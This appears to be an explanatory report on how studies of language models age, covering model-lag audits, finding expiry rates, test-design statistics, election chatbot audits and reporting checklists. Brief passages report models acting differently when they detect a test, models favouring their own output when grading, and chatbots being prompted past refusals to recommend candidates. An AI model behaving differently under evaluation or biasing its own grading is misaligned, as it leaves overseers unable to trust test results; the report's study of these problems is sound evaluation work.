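|---|---|
| Assumed no delay before publication | 14.84 |
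| Assumed 180 days | 10.45 |
| Assumed 365 days | 3.83 |
| Used only papers that gave a date | 3.52 |

In the first three rows, the researchers used a paper's own date where it gave one.

The last figure is the most reliable for the papers it covers, but those papers may not be typical. Medical papers gave a test date far more often than coding papers (28% versus 5%), and researchers who record dates may also take more care over which model they test. The true median for the whole literature could be well below 10.45, and the audit gives no precise estimate of it.

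The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year from March 2023 to April 2026. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points equals about ten months of progress, and a gap of 3.52 points equals a little over three months. Both gaps are as of the day of the test, so anyone reading the paper later has to add the time since then.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because the models in published papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones. It grew under every assumption about dates that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and on two other capability scales, although the rate varied.

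Some of the apparent delay comes from vague names. The audit lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best model in 810 papers from 2025, about 9% of that year's total. Only 174 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5 although the product had moved on to newer models. When Gringras and Salahshoor interpreted the name according to the date, the overall median gap fell only to 9.01, so vague names do not explain most of it.

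Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions had larger gaps, as would be expected if weak models were the main reason for pessimism, and found no significant difference. Gaps were 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones (95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). Both ends of that range are tiny compared with the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Old models therefore do not seem to have made the literature as a whole more negative, perhaps because researchers also published favourable results about them.

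A correct measurement of GPT-3.5 is still correct even if better models exist. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

### The growing lag in medicine

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the age of the models named in medical papers rather than their capability. They searched PubMed for records on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026 and found 11,628. For the 5,775 with a datable model in the title or abstract, they counted the quarters between the newest model's release and the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen.

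Some increase in the average lag was inevitable, because ChatGPT was new in early 2023 and studies of it could not yet lag far behind its release. If researchers had kept testing the same models, those models would have become one quarter older every quarter unless their developers updated them. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023.

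The actual lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, compared with 0.753 for the fixed mix. The switch to newer models therefore offset

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

of the expected increase. Medical researchers were updating their choice of models, but not fast enough to keep the lag from growing.

Randomised trials tested much older models than preprints did. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. In 62% of the trials and 16% of the preprints, the newest model named belonged to a family whose last release was before 2024. Among papers that named a family still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues concluded that trials lag mainly because of which models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time.

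The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. If a team began a trial of GPT-3.5 in spring 2023 and published it in 2025, the analysis would count it as a trial of a discontinued family, although the model was current when the team chose it. For families still in development, the analysis assumes that researchers used the newest version available at publication. A two-year trial of an early version of GPT-4 would therefore seem to have little or no lag.

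Both rules hide the effect of slow research, and the comparison within active families included only 22 trials. Most likely, old models and long trials both contributed, but this study cannot establish how much each did.

Model names also make the lag hard to measure. The analysis put GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in one family, with a median lag of eight quarters across 2,070 records. Researchers who wrote "ChatGPT" in 2025 had probably used a newer model, which would make their lag look too long. For families such as GPT-4, assuming that studies used the newest version makes the lag look too short. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed instead that every study had used the first release in its family, the lag grew about twice as fast.

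Reviews were also far behind. Of those that named a model, 65% covered only discontinued model families. This matters for later citations because many readers use reviews as summaries of the field. A review from 2026 may look current even though most of its evidence comes from 2023.

### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

A model's age affects some conclusions more than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes *model age*, the time between a model's release and a paper's appearance, from *claim currency*, how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. The statement "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be a valid historical result, but the broader claim that "large language models achieve 68%" can become wrong with the next release.

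Iacono examined 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days overall, 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only three of the 40 clearly updated their results by testing a successor model. Iacono chose the sample by hand to cover many kinds of research and coded it alone, so these figures do not show what is typical of the field.

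Iacono expects scores, rankings and statements about what AI cannot do to become outdated quickly, and findings about trust, learning and work habits to last longer. Iacono did not measure how quickly these findings become outdated, but several results from 2023 fit the proposed classification.

| Finding or statement from 2023 | Kind of claim | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 scored just under 60% on sample medical licensing questions | Score | GPT-4 scored 84% on the same questions |
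| ChatGPT came last or nearly last in four law school classes | Ranking | In a 2026 study, law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' in 75% of blind comparisons |
| "GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree" | Inability | In August 2026 an MIT committee concluded that current AI could produce credible solutions to almost any written undergraduate assignment |
| Two lawyers relied on invented cases without checking them | Misuse | By October 2026 a database listed 2,184 court decisions involving AI falsehoods |

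The law school and MIT comparisons do not use the same test twice, so they show that AI's abilities have changed but not exactly how much. The MIT committee's conclusion does not refute the statement about GPT-4, which was limited to that model, though it would refute the same statement about AI in general.

Claims that AI cannot do a task are especially easy to disprove, because one model that succeeds is enough. Findings that a model can do a task usually hold for longer, since later models tend to be more capable, but an update can still change how a model responds to the same prompt.

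Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how long findings about language models last. For each of 50 widely cited findings, they repeated the experiment on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect was left by the end of that period, and counted the finding as expired if a fifth or less remained.

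| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, invented names of software packages, weak resistance to prompts designed to get around safeguards |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own output when acting as judges |

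Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references it gave, one of the findings that are now out of date. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, although some other models still did. GPT-4 had already done much better in the original study, so the 55% rate never applied to the best model of the time.

The 44% expiry rate does not apply to all research on language models, because developers were more likely to know about widely cited faults and train their models to avoid them. Obscure faults may last longer. A finding labelled expired can also still hold for individual models, since the label depends on the overall trend. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that a fault found in 2023 still exists.

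Findings about how people use the answers have held up better, even when they concern the same fault. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932, and preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The warning to check references still applied, although GPT-3.5's 55% was long out of date by then.

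This figure is from a year before the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, so it does not show how many invented references people are publishing with those models. Better models could reduce the number even if nobody checks references more carefully. Findings about people also depend on what the technology does, so the results of the Oxford trial may not hold for newer chatbots.

Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that GPT-4o's lead over Command R+ in the Oxford study is weak evidence of how those models' successors would compare. Reiter finds it more interesting that people using any of the three chatbots did worse at naming relevant conditions than people without one. GPT-5.4 might do better, Reiter writes, but "we cannot just assume this is the case", so a new trial would have to test it.

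Someone has to run that trial, preferably not only the company selling the model. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on the development of AI systems are inside the companies that build them. Companies would never have to answer an independent study if they could dismiss each one because a newer model had come out.

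## How to test a new model quickly and reliably

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Two days later, researchers in China asked it and four other models 30 patient questions about sight loss caused by brain disease. They collected all 150 replies in one day and published the results ten weeks later in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Independent researchers can therefore test a model while it is still new, but it is harder to produce a result that readers can still interpret after a newer model has replaced it.

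### Nine steps

| Step | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the claim before testing | An exam score turns into a statement about professional ability |
| Fix the snapshot and settings | Nobody can tell which system produced the replies |
| Use unpublished questions | The model may have memorised the answers |
| Repeat some of the prompts | Ordinary variation looks like improvement or decline |
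| Choose a sensible comparator | The chatbot beats people who were not trying, or who had already failed the exam |
| Blind the graders | Graders favour or mark down the chatbot |
| Report an interval with each score | Seven right answers out of ten look like a pass |
| Release the transcripts and grades | Mistakes in the questions or grading stay hidden |
| Put the model and date in the conclusion | An old result becomes a claim about present AI |

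A team needs to choose its claim first because the claim determines how large the test must be. Suppose the team wants to say that a model gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5% of its replies. A model with a true rate of 5% would answer 59 questions without giving dangerous advice slightly less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). To make the claim with 95% confidence, the team therefore needs at least 59 questions and no dangerous replies. For a claim of fewer than 1%, it needs 299 questions. With no dangerous replies to 30 questions, it could claim only that the rate was below about 10%.

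The claim being tested also determines the settings. To find out what patients see, researchers should keep the product's normal settings. To find out whether a model can do a task at all, they should give it the tools and reasoning time that suit the task. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, in which such choices affected the results on some tasks much more than changing the model version did. Li and colleagues set reasoning to the highest level and turned web search off. This made the five models easier to compare, but the results show neither what a patient would normally see nor the best the models could do.

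A team cannot always test a fixed snapshot of a model. Li and colleagues recorded the exact name that each company's API used, but they could not verify that any of the five names referred to a fixed version. In that case, a team can repeat a few of the questions at the end of the test, which would reveal a large change in the model but not a small one.

A team can't keep its questions unpublished if it releases full transcripts, because the transcripts contain the questions. One solution is to write more questions than the test needs, use a random half for the first test, and keep the rest for the next model. The team can then release the first half in full and give independent reviewers access to the second.

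A good comparison for a new model is whatever people would otherwise use. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that it was important to compare AI with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. For that comparison, NPR counted only failures to challenge a false story in any way, a measure it could apply to both chatbots and search tools.

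Removing the models' names is not enough to blind graders. Li and colleagues hid the models' identities and shuffled the replies, but Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 1,338 words (counting each Chinese character as a word) and ChatGPT averaged 499, so a grader who had used both might have recognised them by length. Asking graders to guess which model wrote each reply would show how well the blinding worked.

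### Dividing 600 queries

Suppose a team can collect and grade 600 replies. At three minutes per reply, grading takes one person 30 hours, or 60 hours in total if two people each grade every reply. The team could ask 600 questions once each, 60 questions ten times each, or something in between.

The margin of error depends on two kinds of variation. Some questions are harder than others, and the replies to a single question also vary. If *B* is the variance between questions, *W* the variance between replies to the same question, *n* the number of questions and *k* the number of times the team asks each one, then

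margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*).

For a model that is right 70% of the time, *B* and *W* add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose *B* is 0.15 and *W* is 0.06. If the test were run twice, the model would then be right in one run and wrong in the other on 12% of the questions. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer to a question that the model gets right 80% of the time.

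| Questions | Times asked | Margin of error (points) | Chance of catching an occasional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | ±3.7 | 20% |
| 300 | 2 | ±4.8 | 36% |
| 200 | 3 | ±5.7 | 49% |
| 120 | 5 | ±7.2 | 67% |
| 60 | 10 | ±10.0 | 89% |

Asking more questions always gives a better estimate of the average score than repeating the same ones. Repeating questions is better for finding those that the model sometimes gets wrong, which matters when a single bad answer could hurt someone.

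A mixed design keeps most of the advantages of both approaches. The team asks 480 questions once, then picks 30 of them at random and asks each four more times, which also takes 600 queries. The average, calculated from the first replies only, has a margin of ±4.1 points, and the 30 repeated questions show roughly how much the replies vary.

A team may run out of good questions before it uses up its queries. If it has only 120 questions, asking each one five times instead of once narrows the margin of error only from ±8.2 points to ±7.2, and adds 480 replies to grade. The team would do better to spend that time writing more questions.

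To compare two models, the team should give both the same 300 questions. If exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about ±5 points. If each model were given a different set of 300 questions, the margin would be about ±7 points.

### Voting questions and the developer interface

Large tests can still leave basic questions open. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead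 a voter, for example about a deadline. On these questions, about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's contained wrong or outdated information.

NPR reported the results to a national audience on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

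Anthropic's objection is plausible because Claude's website adds default instructions to every conversation, and the company had recently changed them to improve Claude's replies to people asking for voting advice. But this does not show that the web answers were more accurate. IFPG's comparison could show whether they were, if IFPG published the questions and grades.

Researchers could run a public test without much difficulty by putting 300 voting questions through both routes on the same day and grading the answers without knowing which route produced them. If exactly one of the two answers was right on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error would again be about ±5 points, small enough to tell whether Claude's website was wrong a third of the time, as in the IFPG result, or only a tenth.

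The API result would matter even if the website did better, because other companies build their own services on the API. The ranking of the seven services is more open to doubt, because it would partly reflect how each service was accessed if Claude ran without its usual safeguards and the others had theirs.

In early 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half the answers inaccurate. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

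NPR also ran a smaller test, with three imaginary New York voters. All five chatbots first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought this response and did not represent normal use. NPR's test showed that chatbots could easily be made to recommend candidates, while OpenAI's objection would be a good one against a claim about how often they do. Anthropic said that in one week of September, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, or a thousand in every ten million, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

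### What the reporting checklists cover

Journals can require some of these steps. Medicine has at least three checklists for studies of language models: MI-CLEAR-LLM (2024), TRIPOD-LLM (2025) and CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (2025). In 2026 Gringras and Salahshoor proposed VERSIO-AI, and Iacono proposed a set of practices that includes a table called Model Facts. Both proposals are meant for any field.

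| Checklist | Studies it covers | What it asks for | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Accuracy tests in healthcare | Version, date, prompts, random variation, independence of test data | Radiology researchers |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Health research using language models | 19 main items and 50 subitems | A large team extending an established medical guideline |
| CHART | Chatbots giving health advice | Model, access route, date, prompts, method of evaluation | An international group including Huo |
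| VERSIO-AI | Tests of what a named model can do | 13 items, including reasoning mode, tools and comparator | Two authors |
| Model Facts | Any study of generative AI | Full settings, with a dated note on newer models | One author |

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that existing guidelines do not apply to the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an ordinary model a task from their field. This claim is too strong for medicine, because TRIPOD-LLM's title describes it as a guideline for "studies using large language models", and CHART, which their list omits, applies to many of these studies. Their argument is stronger for law, education and other fields that medical guidelines do not cover.

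VERSIO-AI asks for some useful details that are easy to overlook, such as why researchers chose a company's cheaper model instead of its strongest. Li and colleagues tested the "Flash" models from Google and DeepSeek, but both companies also offer stronger "Pro" models, so the results should not be read as a ranking of the five companies.

The proposal is unfinished, however. The authors released version 1.2 for 60 days of comment with two different rules for rejecting a paper without review. The rule in the article would reject papers that omit the exact model version, the kind of capability they claim to measure, or whether reasoning mode was on. The rule in the separate specification and journal template would reject papers that omit the version or the test date. The authors acknowledge the conflict. Any minimum rule should require the test date, since the authors had to guess it for most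 papers in their own audit.

Unlike most of the others, Iacono's proposal includes a plan for what happens after the test. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would add a short note listing newer models and saying which conclusions they might affect. Iacono followed the proposal in the same article but could not give the exact version of ChatGPT used to help produce the article, because the product did not show it.

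### Whether checklists change practice

There is little evidence that checklists improve reporting. Reporting in radiology papers did not improve in the months after one of the first checklists appeared, but that was too soon for a fair test. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but they note that a change in reporting would not by itself show that checklists had caused it. In a better test, a group of journals would introduce the same checklist at randomly chosen dates, and researchers would compare papers from journals that had started using it with papers from those that had not.

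Recent studies that followed a checklist are at least easier to assess. Li and colleagues, who used the CHART checklist, reported the date, the model names, the prompts and how they accessed the models, and limited their conclusion to the versions they tested on 15 August. They also warned that finding no significant difference in safety did not mean the models were equally safe, or safe enough. But they asked each question only once, as did the team that tested chatbots on bruised lungs three days later. Both teams disclosed this, as they should, but it is still a weakness in their studies.

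*Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found 46 tools for clinical AI research published up to April 2024, of which 26 were guides to reporting and only two assessed the risk of bias. The difference matters because a study can be reported openly and still be wrong. The withdrawn MIT preprint's questions and code were public, but the perfect score it reported was incorrect.

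### Keeping a study current

A trial can take years, by which time its model may be obsolete. Researchers can address this by testing whether access to a leading chatbot helps people, and switching to a newer model when it meets criteria they set in advance. Two of the biology trials did something similar when they added new models partway through.

Switching models during a trial makes the estimate for each model less precise. Suppose 600 people take part, half with a chatbot and half without, and about 40% succeed at the task. If the researchers use one model throughout, the margin of error on the chatbot's effect is about ±8 percentage points. If they use three models in turn, the margin for the average effect stays the same, but it grows to about ±14 points for each model's effect and about ±19 for the difference between two models' effects. Such a trial could show that chatbots help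 without showing whether the newest one helps more.

Each model also needs its own control group, recruited over the same period, because people get better at using chatbots and ordinary tools change too. A Google search can now show an AI-written answer above the links, so a control group with "only the internet" may also be using AI unless the researchers block it.

Living reviews apply the same idea to summaries of research. Reviewers keep searching for new studies and add them to their results. This would help in medicine, where many reviews cover only discontinued models, but someone has to pay for the work every month. A living review can't be more current than the studies it includes. It should report each model separately, since a combined average would rise or fall with the mix of models. Iacono suggests that reviewers also record what kind of claim each study makes, because scores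 go out of date faster than findings about people.

The cheapest option is to rerun part of a study on a newer model just before publication. Iacono found few papers that had done this. A full rerun can be expensive, so Iacono recommends a small set of "sentinel" cases chosen in advance, such as hard questions, important failures and borderline results. It is still unknown whether these cases predict the results of a full rerun.

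Testing a new model only on the questions the old model got wrong can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the old model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong, and its answers vary as much as in the example above. If researchers asked it those 60 questions again, it would get about 12 right by chance, so its score on them would rise from zero to 20% even though the model had not changed. To avoid this, researchers can rerun the old model on the same questions or add a random sample of the other questions to the test.

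Money also affects which models researchers test. Li and colleagues bought API access through personal accounts. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that without funding for access, independent researchers may have to test older, free models, leaving only a few wealthy groups to test the best ones. They want funders to pay for access and require full reporting in return, but they have not estimated how much this would help.

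### Problems that remain with more money

Specialist testing organisations can take most of these precautions and still face difficulties. Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that such tasks take more effort to evaluate than standard benchmarks but better represent real work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October edition of these tests had 11 tasks and six models.

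*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The work tasks may have revealed a real difference that the benchmarks missed. But if there were again about 11 tasks, and the gap between the models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, the margin of error would also be about 17 points.

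More tasks would help, but people have to grade them. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so letting a model grade could cause the same problem that inflated GPT-4's score on the MIT test. Using ready-made benchmarks instead is also risky. Epoch had recently reviewed eight of them. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

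Tests also become too easy as models improve, so testers need longer tasks. To compare the models with people, they have to pay skilled workers to do the same tasks. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 20 hours each would require 1,200 hours of work, or 30 full-time weeks for one person. If better models later required tasks ten times as long, the same comparison would take that person nearly six years.

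A model that detects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. This is a serious problem for claims about how a model behaves when nobody is checking, but it matters little for factual questions, such as one about kidney disease, which the model either can or cannot answer.

More queries cannot solve this. If a model identified 95% of 500 cases as likely tests, only 25 would be left to study, and those might differ from the rest in other ways. Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, but they raise privacy problems, and dangerous situations may be too rare in them to study.

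### Urgent warnings

Strict rules could delay a warning until it was useless. IFPG published its interim results on 26 October, eight days before the election, and planned to release its full methods with the final report in early November. If it had waited for the final report, the warning would have come too late for most voters.

A warning about a new model depends more on the quick steps than on the slow ones. Writing hundreds of new questions and grading the answers blind can take weeks, while recording the model, access route, date and prompts takes minutes. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three core items would fit in about two sentences. A single saved conversation is enough to warn voters that a chatbot has given out a wrong deadline.

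A ranking of companies needs more evidence than an overall warning, even in an emergency. If part of Claude's error rate came from how the testers accessed it, a voter who switched to another chatbot because of the ranking might have gained nothing. IFPG could have published the overall warning first and held back the ranking until it had released the comparison between Claude's API and website.

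MIT researchers studying the same election limited their warning to what their evidence supported. They said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the chatbots' accuracy or bias, but that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

Journals can be stricter without delaying warnings, because researchers can post a dated preprint first. Iacono suggests using preprints for results that will soon need updating, and journal articles for conclusions meant to last. The preprint would still have to name the model and the date, since the news media may report it long before a journal has checked it.
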